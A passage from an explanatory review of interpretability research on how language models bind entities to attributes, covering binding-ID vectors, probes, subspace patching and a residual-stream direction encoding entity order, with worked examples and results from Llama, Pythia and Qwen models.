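# Low-rank subspaces for entity binding and entity tracking in language models

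## What entity binding is and how researchers look for it inside a model

Entity binding means linking each entity in a text, such as a box or a person, to its own attribute, such as the box's contents or the person's home city, and not to another entity's attribute. A common test prompt starts with "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M ..." and ends with "Box Z contains the". The model should predict "coffee" as the next word. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) uses this example and treats the boxes as entities and their contents as attributes. Each prompt in its experiments has seven such pairs.

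The answer depends on how the words are arranged. If the coffee and the stone trade places, the prompt contains the same words, but the right continuation is now "stone". The same words can describe 5,040 arrangements of seven objects in seven boxes, one to a box, so a model that retained only an unordered list of the words could only guess, and would be right about one time in seven.

Psychologists studying vision met the same difficulty. Treisman (1996) argued in *The Binding Problem* that some mechanism must tie together the information on each object and keep it separate from the information on others. *Attention and binding in visual working memory* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2019) summarises her feature integration theory, in which early vision analyses colour and shape separately and attention then joins the features at the same location.

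The boxes prompts are based on a dataset that Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster published in 2023. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) reorders its sentences so that the object comes before the box label. With the original order, "Box F contains the apple", a model could answer by string matching, finding the earlier text identical to the query and copying the next word. On the reordered prompts, LLaMA-7B was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. The full task also includes changes of state. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" come between the opening description and the query. The paper treats binding, where nothing changes after the description, as a prerequisite for this harder skill, entity tracking.

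A model also recalls facts that the prompt doesn't supply, such as the capital of France, from its weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same for every text. A fact such as the coffee being in Box Z is true only for one prompt. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) therefore concludes that binding must take place in the activations, the numbers that a model computes afresh for each text. The paper's main test uses both weights and activations. The prompt says that Alice is in the capital of France and Bob is in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city, and then asks for Bob's city. The model can recall from its weights that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but the link between Bob and Thailand exists only in the activations for that prompt.

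### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each token as a residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The activation that most work on binding examines is the residual stream vector at one token and one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary,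 then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer has a feedforward part, which works on one token at a time, and an attention part, which moves information between tokens. Any link between "coffee" and "Box Z" thus has to pass through attention. An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side. In the formulation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a head multiplies residual stream vectors by learned matrices to get a query at the token that receives information, and a key and a value at each token that might send it. The weight that receiving token i gives to sending token j depends on how well query and key match:

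weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the number of dimensions of the head, and the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream of token i. If one key matches the query far better than the rest, the head in effect copies that token's value. Matching and copying use different matrices, so a head can find a token by one property and copy a different one.

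In the models in these studies, a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. In the boxes prompt, "coffee" comes before the label "Z", so the activation at "coffee" cannot contain its box's label, and an attention head at the final "the" cannot find the coffee by matching a key that contains "Z". The model might instead give the coffee and Z tokens a shared mark that does not depend on the label, or it might copy the object from the coffee token to the Z token. Both methods would produce the right answer, so the answer alone does not show which one the model uses.

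### Directions in the residual stream

A mark of this kind may be spread across several numbers in the activation, so researchers look for it in a linear subspace, the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding a few fixed directions. The rank of the subspace is the number of independent directions. Projecting an activation onto a subspace keeps the part that lies along those directions and discards the rest. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a collection of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on.

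Dai and colleagues, for instance, collect the activations of box labels from a thousand prompts, stack them as the rows of a matrix, and keep the first few principal directions. A subspace is low-rank when those directions are few compared with the width of the residual stream. One reason to expect such subspaces in a transformer comes from Elhage and colleagues, who point out that a single attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so different heads can write to different parts of the residual stream without disturbing each other. They add that what a head writes persists unless a later layer removes it.

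However, PCA finds the directions in which activations vary most without using the model's answers, so these directions may be unrelated to which object is in which box.

### Reading information with a probe

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property of the text from activations. If it succeeds on prompts that were not in its training data, the activations contain information about the property. Tang and colleagues trained a hundred probes on the activation at the final "the", one for each object in their dataset, to predict whether that object was in the queried box. A box holds at most three of the hundred objects, so probes that always answered "no" would be right at least 97% of the time. Tang and colleagues therefore also report accuracy for only the objects the prompt mentions. Earlier, in 2021, Li and colleagues decoded the states of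 entities from activations, but Kim and Schuster later found that most of the reported accuracy came from trivial cases, according to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026).

A probe for binding must also do more than detect which words are present. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, make this distinction exact for models that process images. They write F for the list of features in a scene (something is red, something is square), O for the list of objects (there is a red square) and Z for the model's representation. Binding information, over and above the features, is then

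I(O; Z | F) = H(O | F) − H(O | Z, F)

where H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term on the right is what remains open about the objects once one has the features, and the second is what remains open once one has the representation as well. The same sum works for the boxes. Someone who has the words of a seven-box prompt but not the pairings, all of them equally likely, lacks log₂ 5,040, or about 12.3 bits. A representation that encodes the words perfectly and the pairings not at all supplies none of them.

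Huang and colleagues estimate the uncertainty about the objects from a probe's errors. They prove that this estimate can be too high but not too low, so a weak probe will miss information that is there. The result also depends on which tokens they probe. In a scene with several objects, the single token that summarises the image held less than half of the binding information, while the full set of tokens for the parts of the image held almost all of it.

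Even when a probe can accurately read information from a model's activations, that information may have no effect on what the model does next. Dai and colleagues raise this doubt about their own PCA plots, which they call correlative evidence, and then test it by changing the activations.

### Changing information with a patch

Researchers usually make controlled changes to an activation by patching, also known as an interchange intervention. They run the model on two prompts, a target (many papers write "base") and a source, then put an activation from the source run in the corresponding place in the target run and see how the model answers. Feng and Steinhardt describe two extreme outcomes. If the answers stay the same, the activation played no causal part in the task. If the model answers every question as the source prompt would require, the activation contained all the information about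 the context. They expect neither in practice, and the informative results lie in between, where only some answers change. They also freeze the activations of later tokens in the context, which a patched token would otherwise alter, so their experiments examine where the model stores a binding and don't address how it builds one.

Replacing a whole activation is a blunt test, since the source vector brings along everything else it contains. A subspace patch replaces only the part that lies in the chosen directions. With P for projection onto the subspace, the formula that Ferrando and colleagues give amounts to

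patched = target − P(target) + P(source)

Suppose activations have three dimensions, the target activation is (2, 5, 1), the source activation is (7, 3, 4), and the subspace is the first axis. The projection of the target is (2, 0, 0), and subtracting it from the target leaves (0, 5, 1). The projection of the source is (7, 0, 0), and adding it gives (7, 5, 1). The second and third numbers still come from the target. The subspace need not be an axis. If it were the diagonal between the first two axes, the same activations would give (3.5, 6.5, 1).

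The effect of a patch can depend on which direction is patched. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees, and the output is "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. For a target input of (0, 1) the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94, and for a source input of (1, 1) they are 0.60 and 1.28. Patching the first unit from the source into the target gives 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the output stays "false". It would have become "true" if that unit alone represented the first input. If one instead undoes the rotation, patches the first coordinate and rotates again, the values become 0.60 and 1.28 and the output is "true".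 The network therefore represents its first input separately, but along a direction that involves both units. Geiger and colleagues find such directions with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a rotation step by step until patches have the effects that a hypothesis predicts.

The hypothesis takes the form of a simple causal model that must predict a particular answer for each patch. For example, the hypothesis might be that the model stores, at the label in the query, whether the question is about the first, second or third box, and then fetches the object with the same number. The target prompt asks about Box Z, the first box. The source prompt has other objects and labels, and asks about its third box. If the patch carries the number three, the answer should change from "coffee" to "map", the third object of the target prompt. A change to "stone" would not match this prediction,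 and an object from the source prompt would suggest that the patch had carried the object itself.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches for which the network gives the same output as the hypothesised causal model. If 150 of 200 patches produce the predicted object, the accuracy is 0.75. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure how faithful a hypothesis is to the network. The accuracy is an average, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) objects that it does not show how the failures are distributed. At 0.75, the hypothesis could be failing on scattered prompts, or it could be right for some kinds of prompt and always wrong for another.

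When a patch changes the answer from "coffee" to "map", the part of the activation inside the subspace was enough, at that token and layer, to redirect the answer on those prompts. The result leaves open what the subspace represents. The third box is also the furthest along in the example, so the patch could have carried either an ordering number or a token position, and only prompts that separate the two can show which. Other parts of the model may also carry the same information, and the model may not rely on this subspace when nobody intervenes, since a patch can itself set off effects in later components. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. Ferrando and colleagues note that other components sometimes compensate for a disturbed one, which can make a component that matters in ordinary use seem to have no role.

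## Binding vectors that link an entity to its attribute

In 2023 Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a language model gives an entity and its attribute a shared mark, which they call a binding ID. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes this as the first such proposal its authors know of.

They hypothesize that the model numbers the entity-attribute pairs in a text from 0. The activation at entity k contains the entity and the number k, the activation at attribute k contains the attribute and the same number, and neither contains anything else that affects the answer. When a question names an entity, the model retrieves the attribute with the same number. The number doesn't depend on the words, so Alice and France in one text would have the same number as Dan and Japan in another if each pair comes first in its text.

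Most of the tests use the prompt about Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, a task called CAPITALS. Every name, country and capital is a single token, and the prompt ends with "Bob lives in the city of", so the next token is the answer. The model is LLaMA-30b unless stated otherwise.

### Swapping activations and moving them

If the hypothesis is right, replacing the activation at a single name or country should change only that item, a property Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability. Suppose a second prompt puts Carol in the capital of Italy and Dan in the capital of Japan. Replacing France's activation with Italy's should move Alice to Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok. Replacing Alice's activation with Carol's should make Paris the answer to a question about Carol. After both replacements, Carol should be in Rome, and a question about Alice should have no answer.

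LLaMA-30b behaved as predicted. In the last case it spread its probability about evenly over the candidate cities. Each patch replaced the activations at every layer, and a patch on a name included the token after it, because that token also carried binding information.

The country swap is also evidence against a simpler mechanism, in which the activation at the country contains the person's name. The activation at "France" could contain "Alice" in "Alice lives in the capital city of France", because the name comes first. But Italy's activation would then have contained "Carol", and a question about Alice would not have matched it. The model still answered "Rome", which makes sense if Italy and France carry the same mark, the one for a first pair.

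The model might still find a country by its place in the text. The second prediction, position independence, is that moving the activations around makes no difference as long as their IDs stay the same. One can test this because of how LLaMA and Pythia models handle position. They use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's index:

score(m, n) = (Rₘ W_q xₘ) · (Rₙ W_k xₙ)

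Here x is the activation, W_q and W_k are the head's query and key matrices, and Rₙ is the rotation for index n. The model applies the rotation in each layer when it computes attention, rather than adding the index to the residual stream at the start. One can therefore replace Rₙ with the rotation for another index without changing xₙ. Later tokens then attend to the activation as if it were at that other index.

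Feng and Steinhardt gradually moved the two names past each other until they had swapped places, and did the same with the two countries. If position alone had carried the binding, the answers would have switched completely. But moving the names changed almost nothing, and moving a country later in the text gradually made it more probable, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this drift as a bias, because rotary embeddings tend to reduce attention to distant tokens. Their accuracy measure corrects for it, without using the right answer, by subtracting each country's median log probability across questions about both people before comparing the countries.

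They also argue informally that the two properties together imply that the model uses binding IDs. With two name-country pairs, one can build any arrangement of names, countries and IDs by replacing and moving activations, and the model's answer then depends only on which IDs match.

However, the rotary intervention changes only the position index used when later tokens attend to the activation. It can't remove order information that earlier layers have already written into the activation. If the activation at "Thailand" encodes that this is the second country, changing the index leaves that information in place. The test therefore rules out lookup by token position but not lookup by order, and Dai and colleagues later found that the IDs largely encode order.

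### Binding IDs as vectors

So far a binding ID could be any kind of information in the activation. Feng and Steinhardt next proposed that it is a vector that the model adds to the representation of the word:

activation of attribute a in pair k = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

activation of entity e in pair k = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

The functions f_A and f_E depend only on the word, and the binding vectors b_A and b_E depend only on the pair's ID number. An entity and its attribute may have different binding vectors for the same ID, as long as the model can match them.

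Nobody can observe b_A(k) separately, but an average gives the difference between two of them. Take the k-th country in one random context and the country numbered 0 in another. The difference between their activations is

f_A(a) − f_A(a′) + b_A(k) − b_A(0)

Both countries come from the same pool, so f_A(a) and f_A(a′) have the same mean over many contexts and cancel. This leaves Δ_A(k) = b_A(k) − b_A(0). Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples, and estimated Δ_E(k) for the names in the same way. The vectors b_A(k) themselves can't be determined, because adding a constant vector to all of them and subtracting it from f_A gives exactly the same activations, but the difference is enough to exchange two IDs.

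In the example, France starts with b_A(0) and Thailand with b_A(1). Adding Δ_A(1) to France's activation and subtracting it from Thailand's exchanges their IDs without changing the countries. Alice still has ID 0, which now matches Thailand, so the model should place her in Bangkok. Exchanging Alice's and Bob's IDs instead should have the same effect, because Alice then shares ID 1 with Thailand. After both exchanges, Alice and France both have ID 1, so the answer should return to Paris.

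The table gives the accuracy for questions about the first and the second person, scored against the original text.

| IDs exchanged | Pairs that now match | Accuracy | Accuracy with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Alice–France, Bob–Thailand | 0.99, 1.00 | |
| Countries | Alice–Thailand, Bob–France | 0.00, 0.03 | 0.98, 1.00 |
| Names | Alice–Thailand, Bob–France | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.98, 1.00 |
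| Both | Alice–France, Bob–Thailand | 0.97, 0.99 | 0.97, 1.00 |

A model that had lost track of the pairs would be right about half the time. Accuracy near zero means the model almost always chose the other person's city, as the exchange predicts. Accuracy recovered after both exchanges, which also makes damage an unlikely explanation, because that condition alters more activations than either exchange alone. Vectors with the same lengths as the estimated differences but random directions had almost no effect.

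The exchange also affects answers that require a further step of reasoning. In a harder version of the task, the text states only that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France. The question includes the facts that the person living in Paris likes tan and the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, then asks which colour Elizabeth likes. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on the larger LLaMA-65b, which correctly answered 73% and 79% of questions about the two people. Either exchange alone lowered these figures to between 24% and 28%, and both together restored them to 71% and 77%.

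These results fit a set of separate labels, one for each pair, and a continuous range of vectors equally well. To distinguish these possibilities, Feng and Steinhardt tested vectors that the model had not produced itself, using LLaMA-13b to save computation. They first subtracted the estimated differences from the second pair, so that both pairs had ID 0 and accuracy fell to chance. Then they combined Δ(1) and Δ(2) in various proportions to make new vectors and added one to each pair. These two differences, which came from contexts with three pairs, span a plane.

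When the new vectors for the two pairs lay close together on this plane, accuracy stayed near 50%. When they lay far apart it was consistently high, even for points well outside the triangle formed by the three original IDs. Feng and Steinhardt conclude that binding vectors occupy a continuous subspace with a notion of distance, in which the model can tell two IDs apart only if they are far enough from each other. They speculate that some attention heads compare binding vectors, since an attention score could supply such a distance. The experiment covers a single plane. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt later identified a binding subspace with a method based on the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, according to Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*

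### Other tasks and larger models

If the subspace serves binding in general, vectors from one kind of text should work in another. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt took CAPITALS prompts with three pairs, subtracted the task's own differences to remove the binding information, and added differences estimated on other tasks. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33.

| Source of the vectors | Form of the text | Accuracy on CAPITALS |
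|---|---|---|
| CAPITALS | Alice lives in the capital city of France. | 0.88 |
| PARALLEL | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively. | 0.87 |
| FRUITS | Alice likes eating the apple. | 0.80 |
| SHAPES | The square is green. | 0.71 |
| BIOS | A name, then a short biography | 0.47 |
| Random directions | | 0.31 |
| No vectors added | | 0.30 |

The most informative task is PARALLEL, which lists all the names before any of the countries. No clause contains just one name and its country, yet the vectors work almost as well as those from CAPITALS, so a binding vector is unlikely to merely mark the words of one sentence. In SHAPES the entities are colours and the attributes are shapes, and its lower score suggests that the vectors of different tasks overlap but are not identical. In BIOS an attribute is typically a whole sentence, but the method changes only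 single tokens, so Feng and Steinhardt did not expect it to work there. However, all of these tasks have a first, a second and a third pair, so vectors that encode the order of the pairs would transfer just as well.

Some facts have three parts, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". Feng and Steinhardt paired such statements with others that share one part, such as "Samuel from Italy likes swimming", and exchanged the IDs of one or both of the other parts between the two statements. They tried all six ways of choosing which part to share, which to ask about and which to give as the answer. Accuracy was 1.00 without an exchange, at most 0.03 after exchanging the IDs of one part and at least 0.99 after exchanging those of both. Because the statements share one part, each test only requires telling two pairs apart. A text that also contained a Carol and a Samuel from Japan would require more.

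Feng and Steinhardt tested how the mechanism varies with model size by shifting the IDs of three pairs in a circle (0 became 1, 1 became 2 and 2 became 0) in Pythia and LLaMA models of several sizes. Larger models' answers followed the shift more reliably, and every sufficiently large model in both families showed the effect. Feng and Steinhardt take this as a sign that representations can become more structured, and so easier to interpret, as models grow.

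Larger models are also more accurate on stories. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* reports that accuracy rises from 53.5% for the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) to 89.6% for the largest (12 billion). But the number of pairs that a model can recall from a list need not grow with its size. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured the smallest number of pairs at which recall drops below the midpoint between guessing and the model's recall of a single pair. For five Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, that number was 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4, in order of increasing size.

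The same threshold behaved differently in Qwen2.5, a more recent family, rising from 3 at half a billion parameters to 16 at 7 billion, with a higher value in between. Ravulapalli and Chadha also measured full recall curves for models of up to 3 billion parameters, and the midpoint of these curves grew roughly as the 0.82 power of model size. They note that such curves can't show whether a model has lost a binding or still holds it but fails to retrieve it. Feng and Steinhardt's experiments don't settle this either, because they used only two or three pairs, which most of these models still handle well.

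### Direct binding in a multiple-choice task

Feng and Steinhardt also found a task where binding IDs don't explain the model's answer. The prompt gives two lettered options, "Positive" and "Negative", then a film review, and the model must reply with the letter of the right option. LLaMA-30b couldn't do this when the options came before the review, so they used tulu-13b, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

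Feng and Steinhardt used two prompts with the same answer options but swapped letters. One listed "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and the other listed "A: Negative" and "C: Positive". They copied activations from one prompt to the other, starting from the end of each line and working back. Copying only the activations for the last piece of the word, such as "ative" in "Negative", and the whitespace after it was almost enough to make the model answer with the letters of the other prompt.

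The copied tokens and the order of the options are the same in both prompts. If the tokens' activations contained only the option and a binding ID, copying them would have changed nothing, so they must contain the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. In their account, the activations at the letters do not causally affect the answer.

### How training produces a binding mechanism

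Experiments on already trained models do not show what in training led to binding IDs. To find out, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". The actual sequences used arbitrary tokens instead of words, with new pairings each time. Most of the networks used the architecture of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer.

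To test for binding IDs, they changed the activation at the final token, which names the entity being asked about. They first averaged the activations at that token over questions about the first entity, and separately over questions about the second. For a new question about the first entity, they subtracted the first average from the activation and added the second. If the network then gave the other entity's attribute, they counted a flip. They computed the averages on half of the entities and tested on the other half, so a flip could not depend on information about particular tokens in the averages.

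With a vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens, any of which could be an entity or an attribute, every answer flipped. Li and Webb then restricted some tokens to one role during training, and the flip rate fell to 44% when every token was restricted. The rate also depended on vocabulary size, rising from 23% with five tokens to at or near 100% with every larger vocabulary they tried. Five tokens allow at most 800 different sequences, few enough for a network to memorise.

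The network's design mattered less. A multilayer perceptron, which has no attention and takes in the whole sequence at once, also reached 100%. Li and Webb conclude that varied data, more than any feature of transformers, leads a network to develop such mechanisms. They leave open how a network without attention implements them.

The result supports a mark that is independent of the words, but the mark could still be just a position in the sequence. In this task the first entity is always the first token and the second entity always the third, so averaging over questions about the first entity also averages over questions about the first token. Another of Li and Webb's experiments suggests that position matters. They reversed the order of the two pairs without changing which attribute belonged to which entity, then patched the output of single attention heads from one order into the other.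 Patching either of two heads in the first layer pushed the network towards the wrong attribute, which occupied the position that the right one had held in the other order.

Li and Webb studied when such mechanisms appear using another task, in which a network sees three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB and must complete a new example of the same pattern. Here a flip means that the network follows the other pattern after a similar exchange of averages. With vocabularies of 500 tokens or more, flip rate and accuracy rose together during training. With 50 tokens, the network reached 95% accuracy long before its flip rate rose above zero. It had apparently first learned a solution based on which tokens tend to occur in which positions.

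A much smaller, two-layer network took longer to learn the task but did not go through this stage. Its flip rate was already 96% when its accuracy levelled off. It is unknown whether binding IDs develop in the same order in a large language model.

Wu and colleagues studied in more detail how a related skill develops during training. They trained a 12-layer transformer on short programs with 16 assignments, such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", followed by a final line naming one variable. To find that variable's value, the network had to follow up to four assignments to a digit and ignore other chains of assignments.

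In the first 800 training steps, the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the network had learned to answer with the digit in the first line, or sometimes the second, where the right answer often appeared. Much later, accuracy rose to over 99% as the network began to trace the chains. Runs with five other random seeds went through the same three phases.

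The network kept the early shortcut after it learned the later method. Patching showed that when the answer was on the first line, the digit still moved straight to the end of the program in the first layers, as it had before the network could trace a chain. The shortcut was reliable only for programs of 14 to 17 lines. Accuracy dropped sharply outside that range when the answer was on the first line, but the network handled programs of 2 to 25 lines well when the answer was on a later line. The data also had to rule out easier solutions. In Wu and colleagues' early experiments, which used fewer or shorter distracting chains, models could solve the task by shortcuts alone. This fits Li and Webb's results on varied data.

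The fully trained network also used low-rank subspaces. At the token to the right of the equals sign, Wu and colleagues found 10 principal directions, out of 512 dimensions, that predicted the digit and 26 that predicted the variable on the left. Patching only these directions changed the answer as intended in 92% of cases for digits and 87% for variable names. Because the activation contains the variable's own name, this mechanism is closer to direct binding than to a shared abstract ID. The programs and the multiple-choice prompts both use a single letter followed by what it stands for, but neither study tested whether this format leads to direct binding.

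Wu and colleagues also trained probes to read the values of all variables from the activation at the end of each line. The best probe got 31% of the assigned variables right, so the network does not seem to store all the bindings in any one place, at least not in a form a linear probe can read.

Later training can change how a network binds. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) trained a transformer on lists of up to eight coloured shapes, such as "red circle" and "green triangle", each with its own item label. When asked for the red shape's item, the network was right every time on lists of this length but only 37.2% of the time on longer ones. Patching showed that it relied almost entirely on a pair's position in the list. The token for the queried colour and the token that assigned the shape its item both stored this position, and the network matched the two. The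 position was therefore a shared ID in Feng and Steinhardt's sense, but it failed on the longer lists.

Buzeta and colleagues then trained the same network on pictures of the shapes, followed by a mixture of pictures and text, still with at most eight objects. Accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%, and the network now matched colours and shapes by identity. They attribute this to the fact that a shape can be anywhere in a picture, so its position doesn't help the network find it. Picture training also exposes the network to longer sequences, which might have helped by itself, so they trained the text-only network with meaningless tokens between the pairs. Its accuracy rose to 57.5%, but it still relied mainly on position.

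## A direction that encodes the order of entities

Feng and Steinhardt's binding vectors could be arbitrary labels, or they could encode order. Dai and colleagues looked directly for a representation of order. They define the ordering ID of an entity or attribute as its position among others of its kind, counting from left to right starting at 0, whether or not the text relates it to anything. In the boxes prompt, "coffee" and "Z" have ordering ID 0, "stone" and "M" have 1, and "map" and "H" have 2. Binding IDs and ordering IDs are interchangeable as long as each box holds one object and the text lists the boxes and their objects in the same order.

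### Finding the direction

Each prompt lists seven pairs and then asks about one of them. Dai and colleagues took the activation at the entity's name in the query, such as the "Z" in "Box Z contains the", rather than at its first mention. The letter doesn't indicate the box's order in the list, so if this activation encodes that order, the model must have brought the information from earlier in the prompt.

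They used six datasets of 1,000 prompts. One is the boxes dataset, and the other five have people in place of boxes, with an object that "is sold by", "is applied by", "is moved by", "is brought by" or "is pushed by" a person. These five draw their objects from a pool of 224 single-token words and their names from a pool of 523. Since the words vary from prompt to prompt, a direction that separates all the first entities from all the second ones cannot be a direction for a particular name.

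For each layer of Llama2-7B, they ran PCA on these activations and plotted them along the first two principal directions. In most layers, entities of different order were mixed together. In middle layers such as layer 8, the entities lined up in order along one direction, from first entities at one end to seventh entities at the other. Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and the fine-tuned model Float-7B showed a similar pattern.

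PCA doesn't use the order numbers, so the direction of greatest variation need not follow order. As a check, Dai and colleagues also ran partial least squares, a regression that finds the directions most predictive of a given quantity, here the ordering ID. Its first direction and PCA's first direction both predicted order almost perfectly. The researchers have no theoretical explanation for PCA's success. The uniform prompts probably help, because little besides the name and its order varies at this token.

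### Moving an activation along the direction

To find out whether the direction affects the answer, they asked about the first entity and moved its activation towards the later ones. With consistent matrix dimensions (the paper prints B and its transpose in each other's places), the edit is

x* = x + α B (Bᵀx + βv)

Here x is the activation, a vector of d numbers (4,096 in Llama2-7B). B is a d × 2 matrix whose columns are the two principal directions. Bᵀx gives the activation's two coordinates in the subspace, and multiplying by B turns two coordinates back into a vector of length d. The step v changes the coordinate along the order direction, while the other coordinate gets a fixed value. The number of steps, β, runs from 0 to 6, and α scales the whole edit.

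For Llama2-7B, the edit took place at layer 8 with a step size of 2.5 and α = 3. If p is the original coordinate along the order direction, the new one is

p* = p + 3(p + 2.5β) = 4p + 7.5β

Each step thus moves the activation by 7.5 units. As written, the formula also multiplies p by four, even with no steps at all.

In one prompt, Boxes Z, M, H, L, T, E and F contain the coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, and the query is about Box Z. In another, the query is about Box Q, the first of seven boxes that contain, in order, a letter, boot, fan, crown, guitar, bag and watch. The table compares the model's answers with the objects the steps should reach.

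| Steps added | Expected for Box Z | Answer | Expected for Box Q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stone | stone | boot | boot |
| 2 | map | map | fan | fan |
| 3 | coat | map | crown | crown |
| 4 | string | string | guitar | guitar |
| 5 | watch | watch | bag | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat | watch | watch |

In one prompt, the model repeats "map" and never answers "coat", and in the other it skips the bag. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the clusters, because each ordering ID covers a range along the direction and the ranges don't match the step size exactly. A step can therefore end in the same range if it starts near the beginning, or jump over the next range if it starts near the end. The factor of four would make this worse, since it also magnifies the differences between prompts that start in the same range.

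Two measures summarise the effect over all prompts. The logit difference is the change the edit makes to an object's logit, and the logit flip is the share of prompts in which the model answers with that object. As the number of steps grew, the logit of the original object fell. The logit of each other object rose, peaked when the number of steps roughly equalled its ordering ID, and then fell. With three steps, for example, the object with ordering ID 3 had the largest logit difference and was the most common answer. The six datasets gave similar results. Edits had a clear effect at layers 7 to 15, where order is also visible in the plots, and the strongest effect was at layer 8.

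The edit worked on the other models too. In Float-7B, the largest logit difference for the fifth object was about 10, compared with about 5 in Llama2-7B. Dai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the model more sensitive to order, which might partly explain why it tracks entities better. However, they used α = 5 for Float-7B, so each step moved its activation by 12.75 units instead of 7.5. The larger steps alone could explain the difference.

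In a second version of the experiment, they measured how far apart the orders are instead of choosing a step size:

sₖ = average of (Bᵀxₖ − Bᵀx₀)

x* = x + α B sₖ

Here xₖ is the activation at an entity with ordering ID k. The two-dimensional vector sₖ plays the same role at the query as the difference Δ_E(k) that Feng and Steinhardt added to names in the context. This version, which doesn't multiply the original coordinate, had much the same effect. Adding s₃ raised the logit of the fourth object and made the model answer with that object more often.

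### Order and token position

The second box comes later in the prompt than the first, so a direction that encodes token position would also put the boxes in the right order. Dai and colleagues separated entity order from token position in three ways.

They began some prompts with a fixed statement such as "the PC is in Box Z" and repeated it as needed. Each repetition moves later entities to later positions without changing their order. For example, the next box is the second distinct box after two copies of the statement, but the third after one copy and one other pair, even though its token position is the same. PCA on activations from entities at the same position in such prompts still found a direction along which order increased.

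They also put filler of various lengths before the list, from "OK" to "There is no particular reason". The coordinate along the order direction had a high rank correlation with order and almost none with filler length. This test is limited because the filler shifts all the boxes equally and leaves their distances to the query unchanged.

The remaining test changes those distances by inserting a long run of "ah, ah, ..." between the first pair and the second. The edit worked as before. If one step along the direction meant "a few tokens further on", the edited activation would have referred to an interjection, and the model should no longer have chosen the second object.

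This agrees with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that binding persists when apparent position changes, since their intervention left any information about order in the activation intact. Adding filler words also changes position without changing order. Neither study contains a case where changing position but not order changed the binding.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) tested order against distance more directly in the newer models Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts list facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth" and then ask what Petra eats. Zhou subtracted the activation at the last token of this prompt from the activation when the question is about Freya, and averaged the difference over many lists. The resulting vector should redirect a question from the first fact to the second. Other pairs of facts give similar vectors.

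Adding these vectors to questions about new lists of four facts, with new names and foods, made the model give the intended food in 84% of cases in Qwen, 54% in Gemma and 36% in Llama. Adding random vectors of the same length almost never did. Replacing the whole activation with one from a question about another list had a similar effect. For instance, if that question was about the third fact in its list, the model often answered with the third food in the original list.

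Zhou then lengthened some facts or put filler between them, so that the fact with the right order number was no longer at the usual distance from the question. Where order and distance predicted different answers, the models chose the one predicted by order more often, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama.

Reversing the facts themselves does change their order, and it nearly reversed the direction, as expected. In lists of two facts, the difference between the two questions pointed in nearly the same direction for new names, with average cosines of 0.93, 0.88 and 0.92 in the three models (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). After the facts were swapped, the cosines were −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85.

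### Order without a stated relation

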